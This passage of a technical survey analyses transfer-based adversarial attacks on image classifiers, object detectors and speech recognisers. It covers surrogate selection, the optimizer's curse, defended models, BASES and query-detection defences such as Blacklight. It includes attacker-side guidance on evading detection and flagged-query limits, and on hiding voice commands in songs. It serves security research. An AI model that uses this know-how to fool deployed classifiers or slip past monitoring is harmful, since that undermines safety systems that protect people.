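Choosing the label with the highest estimate does no harm in this example, since all the labels are equally good. If one label had a true rate of 0.60 and the other 18 had 0.50, the best label would have the highest estimate only about 36% of the time, and the true rate of the chosen label would average about 0.54.

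The overestimate shrinks when the options differ more, because chance errors then less often determine which option has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their published figures for this pattern after finding an error in their simulation, but the pattern held.

HET faces the same problem, with few models instead of few runs. Imagine 25 versions of the panda, each of which fools half of all possible victims. If the results are independent, a given version fools all three scoring models with a probability of 1/8. The chance that at least one version does so is

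1 − (7/8)²⁵ = 0.96

The attacker will almost always find a version that fools every scoring model, although its true chance of fooling the victim is 50%. PGD adds a similar bias toward its own surrogate. HET avoids this bias by leaving that surrogate out of the score.

An attacker can remove the winner's curse by choosing a candidate on one set of results and estimating its success on another. For the cat, the attacker runs the winning label another 50 times and ignores the first 50 runs. For the panda, the attacker chooses a version with models B, C and D, then tests it on a new model, E. One new model gives a rough estimate, but the selection no longer inflates it.

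Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that a second paper, published a year after theirs, also used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. A simple version of the adjustment moves every estimate toward the group average, by more when the estimates are noisy and by less when the true rates vary widely. If the true rates for the 19 labels had a standard deviation of 0.10 around 0.50, an estimate of 0.63 based on 50 runs would become about 0.59. If every label gets the same number of runs, this adjustment leaves their order unchanged, so it improves the attacker's forecast but doesn't help them choose a better label.

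None of these corrections closes the gap between surrogate and victim. Fresh runs on Faster R-CNN only improve the estimate of success on Faster R-CNN. In the detector experiment, Cai and colleagues built the PSPM from training photographs and measured the attack on test photographs. The 92.6% was therefore already a fresh result, and the optimizer's curse accounts for none of the 36-point gap at that budget. A separate scoring model can reveal part of the gap, but only if it resembles the victim more closely than the surrogate does.

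### Surrogates that make the same mistakes

Adding more scoring models should make the estimate more precise, but the gain is smaller when the models have similar designs and training data, because they tend to make the same errors.

Suppose each model's result differs from the average over all possible victims by a random error, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The average over n models is then only as precise as the average over

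n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, three models are worth 1.5 independent ones, and thirty are worth 1.9. No number of such models is worth more than two.

Cox and Bunzel similarly argue that testing a company's defences with a second surrogate reveals little new if mostly the same perturbations fool both surrogates.

Whether using similar surrogate models is a problem depends on what the attacker knows about the victim. Three ResNets are a sensible sample if the attacker knows the victim is a ResNet. But if the victim is equally likely to be a vision transformer, the sample leaves out half of the possibilities, and adding a fourth ResNet doesn't fix this.

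### What makes two models respond alike

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out when a perturbation made on a surrogate will also raise the victim model's loss. They approximate the victim's loss as linear in the pixel values, which is reasonable for small changes. If g is the victim's gradient and d is the perturbation, the loss rises by approximately d · g, which is each pixel's change times its gradient value, summed over all pixels.

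The simplest case limits the overall length of the perturbation to ε, instead of the change to each pixel. The best perturbation for the surrogate then points along the surrogate's gradient, ĝ, and the victim's loss rises by

ε × S × R

where S is the length of g and R is the cosine of the angle between ĝ and g. With access to the victim's parameters, the attacker could make R equal to 1, so R is the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

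A similar result holds for the per-pixel budgets used elsewhere. The attacker changes every value by ε in the direction given by the surrogate's gradient. Each change raises the victim's loss if the victim's gradient has the same sign as the surrogate's at that value, and lowers it otherwise. If the victim's gradient values were all the same size and the two models agreed on the sign of 55% of them, the perturbation would keep 10% of its white-box effect (55% minus 45%). Because the panda image has 150,528 values, the combined effect might still be enough to make the victim misclassify it.

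Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers that tell a handwritten 8 from a 9. They trained surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 digits and never queried the victims. When the surrogate's gradient aligned better with the victim's, the perturbations for the two models were more similar, and the transferred attack came closer to matching a white-box attack. A test on Android malware gave broadly the same results.

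They also found that simpler, more strongly regularised models usually make better surrogates. (Regularisation discourages a model from fitting quirks of its training data.) They attribute this to a third quantity, the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attacked input when the surrogate is retrained on different samples of data. If the variance is high, the attack may be exploiting a quirk of one training set. In the digit experiment, the simpler surrogates worked about as well when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate training data. However, an attacker usually has to perturb a picture more before a simple model mislabels it.

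The formula may help explain why choosing a picture helps an attacker more than choosing a perturbation. The victim's sensitivity, S, depends on the picture but not on the perturbation, so an attacker with a fixed picture can't change it. In the straight-line approximation, each surrogate has only one best perturbation for a given picture, so the theory can't explain why one of 25 PGD runs on the same surrogate transfers better than another.

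A zero-query attacker can't calculate S or R either, because both require the victim's gradient, and some victims, such as random forests, have none. In the digit experiment, random forests were easy to fool because some of their decision trees relied on tiny differences. One tree split the pictures by whether a pixel's brightness was above 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Forests were much harder to fool in the malware test, where the attack changed only a few features of each program. A surrogate's usefulness can therefore depend on the kind of perturbation as well as on the victim.

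### A bound for groups of surrogates

Yao and colleagues studied attacks on several surrogates at once. They define the transferability error of an adversarial example as how far its average loss over all possible victims falls below the highest average loss that any perturbation within the budget could reach. An error of zero means no other perturbation within the budget would do better on average.

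They prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, this error is no larger than

4C + √( (18γβ² / N) × ln( 2^(2 + 1/γ) × H^(1/α) / δ ) )

N is the number of surrogates and β is the largest possible loss. C measures how flexibly the surrogates' losses can vary across inputs, and for simple networks its upper limit falls as N grows. H measures how strongly the surrogates depend on one another and equals 1 when they are independent. α and γ come from the proof, where α can be any number above 1 and γ is α/(α − 1).

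The bound gives a mathematical reason to use many different surrogates. As surrogates become more alike, H increases and the guarantee weakens. If two surrogates are identical, the theorem does not apply.

However, the bound is of little use as a numerical guarantee when the attacker has only a few models. The error can never exceed β, so a bound above β adds no information. Even if the surrogates are fully independent and C is zero, the attacker needs more than 90 of them before the bound drops below β with 95% confidence (calculated here from the formula).

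The main theorem also assumes that the victim comes from the same distribution of models as the surrogates. Yao and colleagues describe an extension to other victims, but in general no theorem can guarantee much about a victim unlike any model the attacker has tried. Finally, the bound is on the loss, and a high average loss doesn't always mean that many models are fooled. Suppose a correct answer is +1, a wrong one is −1, and the loss is the squared distance from the correct answer. If every model outputs −0.1 for a perturbed image, the image fools them all with an average loss of 1.21. If half of them output −2 and the rest output +1, the image fools only half, but the average loss is 4.5.

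Experiments support the advice to use more surrogates. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks and attacked a ResNet-18 with up to 18 of them together. Adding surrogates raised the success rate on all three datasets of small images. In one set of tests, disagreement among the surrogates contributed about a tenth as much as the average harm the attack did to them, and in some others it contributed about a hundredth as much.

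Scoring finished images is easier than searching over every possible perturbation. If the attacker draws about 350 scoring models independently from the possible victims, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the HET scores of 25 images are all within 10 percentage points of their true averages. Three models can still give a useful ranking, as the ImageNet results showed, but without that guarantee.

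### Choosing surrogates by similarity

In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Cox and Bunzel propose a more practical way to pick surrogates. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same inputs and scores them from 0 to 1. Citing earlier work, they report that most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, with a median of about 0.45.

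For their mix of surrogates, Cox and Bunzel suggest a similarity of 0.55 or more for the similar ones and 0.35 or less for the dissimilar ones. They present these untested thresholds only as starting points. Both are close to the ends of the usual range, so a company might have to train or collect many networks to find surrogates that meet them. Cox and Bunzel also recommend using more than two surrogates in total, and preferably five or more.

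The method suits defenders, who can run inputs through their own model and compare the results with any surrogate's. A zero-query attacker can only use it to compare the surrogates with one another. That would at least help them avoid using three models that give nearly the same answers, but it would not show which of three dissimilar models is closest to the victim.

### Defended victims

An estimate can be especially inaccurate when the victim has a defence that the surrogates lack. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while training it and teach it to label the attacked pictures correctly.

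Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks in *RobustBlack* on two versions of ResNet-50, an undefended one with ordinary training and a defended one with adversarial training. The attacks that needed surrogates used undefended ones, and the perturbation budget was 4. Eleven of the 13 attacks fooled the undefended version more than 40% of the time, and the strongest reached 90%. All 13 fooled the defended version less than 17% of the time.

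Attacks that relied on transfer alone did much worse. Ten such attacks succeeded between 0.9% and 2.9% of the time against three adversarially trained networks of different sizes. Ranking can't make up for so few successes, because if 3% of an attacker's images would work, even a perfect ranking gives a success rate of only 15% among the top fifth.

A victim's defences can partly explain why a surrogate's estimate is wrong. Demontis and colleagues found that strongly regularised victims have smaller gradients, which makes any perturbation less effective. Adversarial training also tends to smooth a model's loss. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and found that those of defended victims aligned better with those of defended surrogates than with those of undefended ones, even when the models' designs were very different.

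### Do defended surrogates transfer better?

If defended models have similar gradients, an attacker might do better with a defended surrogate. In three recent papers, this helped against defended victims, but the results for undefended victims conflict.

In Djilani and colleagues' tests, switching to defended surrogates raised the average success rate against defended victims by 6.4 percentage points but lowered it against an undefended victim by about 35 points. The success rate of one transfer attack, GHOST, rose from 0.5% to 8.2% against a strongly defended transformer and fell from 49% to 18% against the undefended ResNet-50.

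Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) found the same pattern in a larger study of nine attacks and 181 models, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They conclude that attackers do best when they match the defender's choice.

Awad and colleagues, by contrast, found that defended surrogates did better against both kinds of victim. They report the victim's accuracy on the attacked pictures, which also reflects mistakes the victim would have made without the attack. Defended models make more of those mistakes, so the table below shows the drop in accuracy instead. The drops for Awad and colleagues are calculated from their published tables. The other column uses ImageNet results with a moderately robust surrogate.

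| Surrogate and victim | Awad and colleagues, budget 16 | Fenaux and colleagues, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate, undefended victim | 45.4 points | 33.2 points |
| Defended surrogate, undefended victim | 51.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Undefended surrogate, defended victim | 16.2 points | 1.7 points |
| Defended surrogate, defended victim | 51.2 points | 4.2 points |

Correcting for ordinary mistakes weakens one of Awad and colleagues' claims. They describe attacks from one defended model on another as the strongest case, with the victim's accuracy falling to 13%, compared with 27% for undefended victims. But the defended victims started about 14 points lower, and the two drops are almost equal. (As a share of the starting accuracy, the defended victims did lose more, 80% against 66%.)

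The correction doesn't resolve the conflict over undefended victims, because it affects both kinds of surrogate equally. It is more likely that the papers disagree because they study different degrees of defence. Awad and colleagues trained their defended models with a budget of 2 and attacked with a budget of 16. White-box PGD with a budget of only 5 cut their defended DenseNet-121 to 8% accuracy. The other two papers took their defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, and attacked ImageNet models with its standard budget of 4. The best model that Djilani and colleagues tested still labelled almost 60% of pictures correctly under a strong white-box attack with that budget. An attack that often fails on the surrogate itself produces few successful perturbations that could transfer to the victim.

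A light defence may help a surrogate as regularisation does, by smoothing away its peculiarities, while a heavy one may leave it with too few weaknesses in common with ordinary models. Djilani and colleagues draw a similar distinction between mildly and extremely robust models. The LGV attack provides some evidence for this. It retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate before making the perturbation, and both groups suspect that this retraining undoes much of the defence. With a defended surrogate, LGV still fooled the undefended ResNet-50 81% of the time, compared with 87% with an undefended one.

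None of the three papers separates the strength of the surrogate's defence from the size of the attack. Awad and colleagues also used only one attack, designed to transfer between architectures. Even in their results, an undefended surrogate sometimes did better than a defended one against an undefended victim from the same family. For example, attacks made on the undefended DenseNet-121 left the larger DenseNet-201 with 8% accuracy, compared with 12% for attacks made on the defended DenseNet-121.

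Fenaux and colleagues tested whether more robust surrogates transfer better to defended victims. They used ten defended models of increasing robustness as surrogates and found correlations between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. They interpreted this as no relationship. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could easily be due to chance, but the test can't rule out a moderate effect either.

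### When the attacker doesn't know whether the victim has a defence

Matching the victim's defence requires information that a zero-query attacker may lack. Fenaux and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which each side chooses between a defended and an undefended model. For one gradient-smoothing attack on CIFAR-10, the victim mislabelled these shares of pictures:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
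|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.6% | 15.7% |
| Defended | 29.8% | 29.5% |

The attacker loses 56 points by wrongly using a defended surrogate, but only 14 by wrongly using an undefended one. If q is the probability that the victim is defended, the two surrogates do equally well when

55.7 × (1 − q) = 13.8 × q

which gives a q of about 0.80. The attacker should therefore use the undefended surrogate unless they are at least 80% sure that the victim has a defence. The same calculation for ImageNet gives 78%.

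Fenaux and colleagues also calculated how much the attacker gains if the defender reveals which model it uses. The attacker gained in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 percentage points. These gains are for a defender who already plays the best strategy, which usually means using a defended model most of the time. An attacker facing a real company, which may have no defence, could gain much more from knowing this.

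The same uncertainty affects how an attacker should score finished images. The score should weight each kind of model by how likely the victim is to be that kind. If the attacker thinks there is a 30% chance that the victim is defended, defended models should carry 30% of the weight. A plain average over three undefended models amounts to assuming that chance is zero.

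## What would a few queries buy the attacker?

A few-query attacker can send a picture, see whether it worked and try again. Cai and colleagues compared their zero-query attack with such an attacker and concluded that a single attempt guided by the PSPM succeeds more often than "up to three rounds of the few-query scheme". The claim holds in only some of their experiments, and the few-query attacker they tested uses its rounds badly.

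### Adding one object at a time

The few-query attack is a version of the one that Cai and colleagues published in 2021. The attacker has the co-occurrence matrix but not the PSPM. Suppose again that the goal is to make a detector label the sofa in a living room as a boat. The attacker does the following:

1. Run PGD to change the sofa to a boat, leave the cat and the television alone, and send the picture.
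2. If that fails, pick a new label for the cat at random from the labels that occur with boats. Run PGD again with both changes and send the new picture.
3. If that fails too, pick a new label for the television in the same way, keep the other two changes and send a third picture.

The attack stops when it first succeeds or runs out of attempts. Unlike the 2021 version, it gives every permitted label the same chance.

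The 2022 results cover up to six attempts, but the printed algorithm allows only as many attempts as there are objects in the photograph, and some test photographs contain just two. The 2021 attack could make further attempts by causing the detector to report objects that weren't there. Cai and colleagues don't say whether the 2022 version does the same.

Their labels for the results are easy to misread. "Few-Query 2" means an attack that builds on two earlier queries, so it is the third attempt. The rates are also cumulative, so the figure for the third attempt includes every photograph on which the first or second attempt worked. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, RetinaNet as the victim and a budget of 50 on VOC, the results were:

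| Attempt | Fooling rate so far | Added by this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| First | 29.8% | 29.8 points |
| Second | 35.8% | 6.0 points |
| Third | 48.0% | 12.2 points |
| Fourth | 55.4% | 7.4 points |
| Fifth | 60.0% | 4.6 points |
| Sixth | 61.8% | 1.8 points |

The single attempt with the PSPM fooled RetinaNet 51.2% of the time, which puts it between the third and fourth attempts.

### Does one attempt beat three?

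Each of the three experiments (Faster R-CNN on VOC, Libra R-CNN on VOC and Faster R-CNN on COCO) has 15 black-box results, one for each combination of victim and budget. By a count from the published tables, the single PSPM attempt beat two few-query attempts in 15, 9 and 8 results respectively. It beat three attempts in 9, 1 and 1 results, and it never beat four.

The averages over the 15 results, also calculated here, look like this:

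| Photographs and surrogate | One PSPM attempt | One few-query attempt | Two | Three | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 47.9% | 30.3% | 38.7% | 47.5% | 53.8% | 61.4% |
| VOC, Libra R-CNN | 37.2% | 28.3% | 35.4% | 41.3% | 46.6% | 52.6% |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 33.1% | 23.7% | 31.7% | 36.9% | 40.2% | 44.4% |

In the first experiment, one PSPM attempt succeeds about as often as three few-query attempts. In the others, its success rate falls between the rates for two and three attempts. Even in the first experiment, PSPM's average lead over three attempts is only 0.4 points, far too small to distinguish from chance with 500 photographs.

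The budget matters too. At a budget of 10, three attempts beat the single attempt against every victim in all three experiments. When the victim compressed each picture as a JPEG, the single attempt beat three attempts in 4 of 15 results.

### What the comparison leaves out

The few-query attacker's early pictures will probably fail the check because they leave conflicting objects in place. In the living room, the first picture changes only the sofa, so the check rejects its list. The second picture also fixes the cat but leaves the television, so the check should reject that list as well. The attacker could have predicted both rejections from the co-occurrence matrix before sending any queries. These pictures can succeed only if the detector happens to miss or mislabel the conflicting objects.

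ZQA, which plans for every object at once, averaged 44.9% in the first experiment, against 30.3% for the first few-query attempt. Neither attack had used feedback at that point, and neither used the PSPM. One PSPM attempt beats one few-query attempt by 17.6 points, so 14.5 of those points come from planning for the whole scene at once and only 3.1 from the PSPM.

A fairer comparison would use an attacker that has the PSPM and can also retry. This attacker would send the PSPM's plan first and, if it failed, a second plan with different labels. Cai and colleagues did not test this, but their results give a lower bound on its success rate. Against RetinaNet at a budget of 50, the first attempt alone would succeed 51.2% of the time. Following it with the first five few-query plans would raise the rate to at least 60.0% over six attempts, because those five plans already reach 60.0% on their own.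 The rate would be higher if the PSPM's plan works on some photographs where the other five fail. If the outcomes were independent, it would be about 80%, but the plans probably tend to fail on the same photographs.

The victim returns the label and position of every object it detects, but the few-query attacker uses this only to decide whether to stop. The next plan doesn't change if the sofa vanishes from the list or the detector labels it a chair. The experiment therefore measures how much extra attempts help, but not how much the attacker could gain by learning from the results. An attacker who sent all six pictures without seeing any results would get at least one through just as often (61.8% of the time in the RetinaNet example), though they would send more pictures than necessary.

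Extra attempts still help a lot. In the first experiment, a second attempt added 8.4 points on average, nearly three times as much as the PSPM added to a single attempt.

### Using surrogates for the first guess

Other researchers have tried to learn more from each query. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) tested three ways to combine surrogates with queries, and only one worked reliably.

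The attacker makes an adversarial example on a group of surrogates and sends it to the victim. If it fails, the attacker switches to an attack guided by the victim's confidence scores, starting from the failed example instead of the original picture. The idea is that a failed example is often most of the way to the region where the victim makes a mistake.

On CIFAR-10, this cut the average number of queries that one score-guided attack needed per targeted adversarial example from 1,203 to 276, and raised its success rate from 92.9% to 98.2%. Much of the reduction came from pictures on which the first guess worked, which took one query each. But the average also fell for pictures on which the first guess failed, from 2,143 queries to 781. On ImageNet, where the first guess worked only 3.4% of the time, the average for another score-guided attack fell from 18,797 queries to 14,430.

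The benefit nearly disappeared when the victim had adversarial training and the surrogates didn't. On CIFAR-10, the attack then needed only about 4% fewer queries, compared with about 20% fewer when the surrogates were adversarially trained too. So the surrogate has to suit the victim here as well.

The second idea was to retrain the surrogates on the victim's answers as they came in. This raised the transfer rate on MNIST from about 61% to between 75% and 77%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from about 66% to 20% with one attack and 41% with the other. Suya and colleagues suspect that the answers were too similar to be good training data, since they all concerned slight variations of the same few pictures. The third idea was to steer the search with the surrogates' gradients, which they dropped after finding that these gradients were almost at right angles to the victim's.

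### An earlier ranking method

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* also contains a zero-query ranking. It appeared three years before the work of Levy and colleagues, who knew of no earlier method. Suya and colleagues consider an attacker who has many pictures and wants a few successes with as few queries as possible. Before sending any queries, the attacker sorts the adversarial examples by how many surrogates they fool, and then by how few PGD steps were needed to make them. Easy success on the surrogates suggests that the picture will be easy to attack on other models too.

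The test of the ranking used 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and a victim model with adversarial training. With three undefended surrogates, the attacker needed an average of 20.4 queries to find ten successes when trying the pictures in ranked order, and 100.8 in random order. So about half of the top-ranked pictures worked (10/20.4), compared with about a tenth of all the pictures. With two defended surrogates, the attacker needed 11.8 queries in ranked order and 26.0 in random order.

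After one query per picture, the attacker could use the victim's confidence scores to rank the failed pictures by how close they had come to succeeding. With this ranking, the attacker needed 1,248 queries to find ten more successes, compared with 3,465 when ranking by the surrogates' PGD steps and 26,336 in random order.

Ranking explains little of the paper's most striking result, though. For targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet pictures, the first success took 28 queries with the full strategy and 15,046 with a random order. The saving came from trying every picture once before returning to any of them, whereas the random attacker makes up to 10,000 queries on each picture before moving to the next. Three of the 100 first guesses worked, so an attacker who tried each guess once in random order would get a first success after about 25 queries on average (101/4). The ranking therefore gave no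 visible help in this test.

### Searching over the surrogates' weights

Attacks guided by scores usually take many queries because they search over every pixel value. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* describes BASES, a method that searches over about 20 numbers instead.

The attacker gives each of 20 surrogates a weight and uses PGD to lower the weighted sum of their losses. The first picture uses equal weights, so it is an ordinary transfer attack on a group of models. If it fails, the attacker picks one surrogate and makes two new pictures, one with slightly more weight on that surrogate and one with slightly less. The attacker sends both, keeps the weights that brought the victim closer to the target label, and moves on to the next surrogate. In effect, the attacker uses the victim's answers to find out which surrogates resemble it.

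In targeted attacks on VGG-19 with a perturbation budget of 16, the first image succeeded 54% of the time. Allowing up to 50 queries raised the success rate to 96%, with an average of three queries per image. Against DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, the attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, with an average of 1.8 queries.

BASES also did better than a hybrid of the kind Suya and colleagues proposed. Against DenseNet-121, the equal-weights image succeeded 75.5% of the time. Searching over pixels when that image failed raised the hybrid's success rate to 83.8% within 500 queries, compared with 99.4% for BASES.

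These rates depend on having the right surrogates. The 20 models included VGG-13 and VGG-16, two DenseNets and a larger ResNeXt, so each of the three victims had a closely related surrogate. With only four surrogates, success rates were much lower. With 20, each query took about 18 seconds of computing on one graphics card, which is acceptable for an attack that needs only three.

In a variant of the experiment for victims that return only a label, the attacker ran the whole search against VGG-19 in place of the victim, saved the series of pictures it produced, and sent them to the real victim in order until one worked. The attacker used the victim's answers only to decide when to stop, as in the few-query attack by Cai and colleagues. Even so, the series fooled five of six victims almost every time. The exception was a large vision transformer, against which the success rate rose from 18%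 with the first picture to 63% with the whole series. The 20 surrogates included only one transformer.

Varied attempts can help an attacker a lot, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. The 25 PGD runs on a single surrogate tended to succeed or fail together, whereas changing the weights on 20 different models seems to produce images that fail for different reasons.

BASES also works on detectors, though on an easier task: the attacker only has to make one object disappear from the detector's list, with no target label and no context check. With two surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16, the first picture worked against RetinaNet 27% of the time, and the success rate rose to 81% within 50 queries. With five surrogates, it reached 100% after an average of two queries. Nobody has published a test of BASES on Cai and colleagues' task, in which the main object must take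 a particular label and the whole list must pass the context check.

### A method with a guarantee

None of these methods promises success on a given picture. *Contract And Conquer*, from March 2026, presents one that does, under certain assumptions.

The attacker first has the victim label 300 pictures: the one to be attacked and the 299 most similar to it in a random sample of 10,000. They train a surrogate on those labels and attack it. If the resulting picture fails against the victim, they add it to the training set with the victim's label, retrain the surrogate and attack again. Each time, they also shrink the search region around the latest failed picture.

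Three assumptions support the proof. The surrogate must agree with the victim on every training picture by at least some margin m. Its output must not change faster than some rate γ as the picture changes. And the attack on the surrogate must always find an adversarial example inside the shrinking region. If δ is the size of the first region and each new one is at most t times the size of the last, the attack must succeed against the victim within k rounds, where k is the first whole number for which

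k ≥ ln(δγ/m) / ln(1/t)

To see why, suppose that every picture so far has failed. The surrogate has learned to label the latest failure correctly, with a margin of m. Once the region around that picture is small enough, the surrogate's output can't change by m within it, so the surrogate can't make a mistake there. But by the third assumption, the attack always finds such a mistake. This is a contradiction, so one of the earlier pictures must have fooled the victim.

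The guarantee therefore depends mostly on the third assumption. If the victim correctly labels every picture within the first region, no adversarial example exists there, so the assumption must fail at some point and the guarantee no longer holds. An attacker can't know in advance whether this is the case.

The bound can also be loose. The experiments used a t of 0.99 and a δ of 0.125 (about 32 on the 0 to 255 scale). If γ were 100 times m, the formula would give about 250 rounds, but a budget of 500 queries allows only about 20 rounds of ten pictures each after the first 300 queries.

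The method succeeded on all 100 ImageNet test pictures against both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using about 490 queries per picture. After a success, it uses any remaining queries to search for a smaller perturbation. Several older methods without a guarantee also succeeded on all 100 pictures with similar numbers of queries, but they usually changed the most altered pixel by more. The attacker has to send 300 pictures before the first real attempt, so the method is of no use to someone who can send only five or six.

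### What if the victim notices failures?

The comparisons so far assume that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. The traveller at the airport does face consequences, and a simple calculation shows how quickly they remove the advantage of retrying.

Suppose the defender notices each failed attempt with the same probability, c, and blocks the attacker from then on. A second attempt then happens only if the first failure went unnoticed, which has a probability of s = 1 − c. A third attempt requires two unnoticed failures, with a probability of s², and so on. For RetinaNet at a budget of 50, the few-query attacker's success rate in percent becomes

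29.8 + 6.0s + 12.2s² + 7.4s³ + 4.6s⁴ + 1.8s⁵

The single PSPM attempt still succeeds 51.2% of the time because it doesn't depend on a second attempt. The two are equal when s is about 0.846, so the break-even c is about 15%. The table gives results for other values, calculated from the published rates.

| Chance that the defender notices a failure | Few-query attacker succeeds | Defender blocks few-query attacker | Defender blocks single-attempt attacker |
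|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 58.0% | 13.9% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 54.6% | 25.1% | 4.9% |
| 15% | 51.5% | 34.1% | 7.3% |
| 20% | 48.7% | 41.3% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 37.1% | 62.3% | 24.4% |

The break-even point varies with the victim and the surrogate. With the same surrogate and budget, it is about 14% against Libra R-CNN and 22% against FoveaBox. With Libra R-CNN as the surrogate and RetinaNet as the victim, it rises to about 38%, because the single attempt does worse relative to the retries. It is also high with a budget of 10, about 36% for Faster R-CNN against RetinaNet.

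Success rates don't account for the harm to the attacker of getting caught. Near the break-even point, both attackers succeed about half the time, but the defender blocks the few-query attacker nearly five times as often. If getting caught harms the attacker as much as a success helps, the break-even point for RetinaNet drops from 15% to about 3%.

These calculations compare an attacker who plans well with one who retries. An attacker who does both would send the PSPM's plan first and then decide whether to continue. The earlier threshold, L / (G + L), applies to each further attempt, but L is now the loss from getting caught multiplied by the chance that the defender notices a failure. If the loss from getting caught is four times the gain from a success (G) and the defender notices 15% of failures, L is 0.6G, and the next attempt needs a success probability above 37.5%. The few-query attacker's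 best later attempt against RetinaNet was the third, which worked on only 19% of the photographs on which earlier attempts had failed (12.2 of 64.2). A cautious attacker with the PSPM would therefore probably stop after one attempt unless the retries were much better planned than these.

### Defenders who remember earlier queries

A fixed chance of detection is a simplification, because a defender who keeps a record gains evidence with each attempt. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system for image classifiers. Attacks that refine a picture step by step must send many nearly identical versions of it, which ordinary users rarely do. Blacklight reduces each incoming picture to a short set of hash values, a fingerprint that stays almost the same when the picture changes slightly. If a new fingerprint overlaps enough with any earlier one, Blacklight treats the picture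 as part of an attack, whichever account it came from.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on five attacks that typically needed thousands of queries. It detected most of them after the first two to six queries. Detection took just under 40 queries on average for one attack, which starts from a picture of something else. When Blacklight rejected every picture it had matched, none of the attacks succeeded, even if the attacker kept querying after the first detection. Li and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew the victim model's exact gradient and so needed far fewer queries. Blacklight caught all of the simulated attacks based on one standard method and 81% of those based on PGD.

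The few-query attack on detectors also sends several versions of one photograph. In the RetinaNet example, the attacker must get four pictures past the defender to reach a success rate of 55.4% and beat the single PSPM attempt. If the defender rejects every picture from the second onward, the rate stays at 29.8%, and if the rejections start with the fourth, it stops at 48.0%. Blacklight usually detects an attack after two to six queries, a range that includes the four this attacker needs. However, Li and colleagues did not test it on object detectors or on attacks with only six attempts, and a perturbation budget of 50 makes the versions differ more than a small budget would.

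A system like Blacklight can't match the first picture to an earlier one, so it doesn't protect against a zero-query attack. Li and colleagues recommend combining it with adversarial training to cover transfer attacks.

### Counting the queries that raise an alarm

Even without a record of similar pictures, most security systems react to what they recognise as bad. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should therefore stop counting all queries equally. A social media company doesn't mind a user who uploads a thousand holiday photographs, but it may suspend one who uploads ten forbidden ones. They call a query flagged if the victim classifies it as bad, and define the cost of an attack as

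Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where the Q terms count queries, c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query costs a thousand to ten thousand times as much as an ordinary one. Facebook's rules at the time imposed a one-day restriction after seven violations and a 30-day restriction after ten.

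Existing attacks did poorly by this measure. At least half of the queries in every attack they examined were flagged. The attack that needed the fewest queries used a median of 328 per ImageNet picture, of which 244 were flagged. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that flagged queries can also lead to human review, and that even a few hundred are enough to alert a defender.

The one picture a transfer attacker sends can fail, and the victim may then flag it. Debenedetti and colleagues describe transfer attacks as perfectly stealthy because they make no flagged queries, but that is true only of the preparation. If every failed attempt in the RetinaNet example counts as one flagged query, the single PSPM attempt produces 0.49 flagged queries per photograph, or about one per success, while the few-query attacker produces 3.1, or five per success. Under a limit of seven violations,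 the PSPM attacker could expect about seven successes before the first restriction, and the few-query attacker only one or two.

*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that attacks designed to avoid flagged queries may send millions of ordinary queries for every hundred flagged, so the ordinary ones become costly too. This matters for long attacks, but hardly at all for an attacker who sends six pictures, because nearly all of the cost then comes from the failures.

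## Do surrogate estimates carry over to speech, deepfake and multimodal models?

The PSPM and HET were tested on fairly small image models trained on public pictures. Other researchers have tried zero-query attacks on speech recognisers, deepfake detectors and commercial chatbots that accept pictures. Most of these attacks don't try to pick the best candidate produced with the surrogates, but their results still show how well success on an attacker's own models predicts success on other kinds of victim.

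### Speech recognition

In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) add a faint sound to a song so that a speech recogniser transcribes the song as a command, such as "open the door". Their surrogates are four small, freely available recognisers, two convolutional and two transformer-based.

The attack starts with a synthetic voice speaking the command. It searches for the place in the song where the voice can be quietest while all four surrogates still transcribe the command, then adjusts the audio using each surrogate in turn. At the end of each round, it keeps the audio only if all four transcribe the command exactly.

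This is a simple form of selection by estimated success, in which audio is kept only if it succeeds on all four models. But the same four models were used to make the audio, so success on them is weaker evidence of success on a new victim than a HET score, which leaves out the model used to make the image. Fang and colleagues did not compare the audio they kept with the audio they rejected, so it is unknown how much the filter helps.

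The reported 100% success rate on four online services, 16 open recognisers, Siri and Alexa means that at least one example worked for each of ten commands. The Siri and Alexa tests used ten examples per command, each played up to three times through a loudspeaker. On average, 6.6 of the ten worked, so an attacker who played one example once would have succeeded at most about 66% of the time. Even if each example had only a 30% chance of working, independently of the others, at least one in ten would work 97% of the time.

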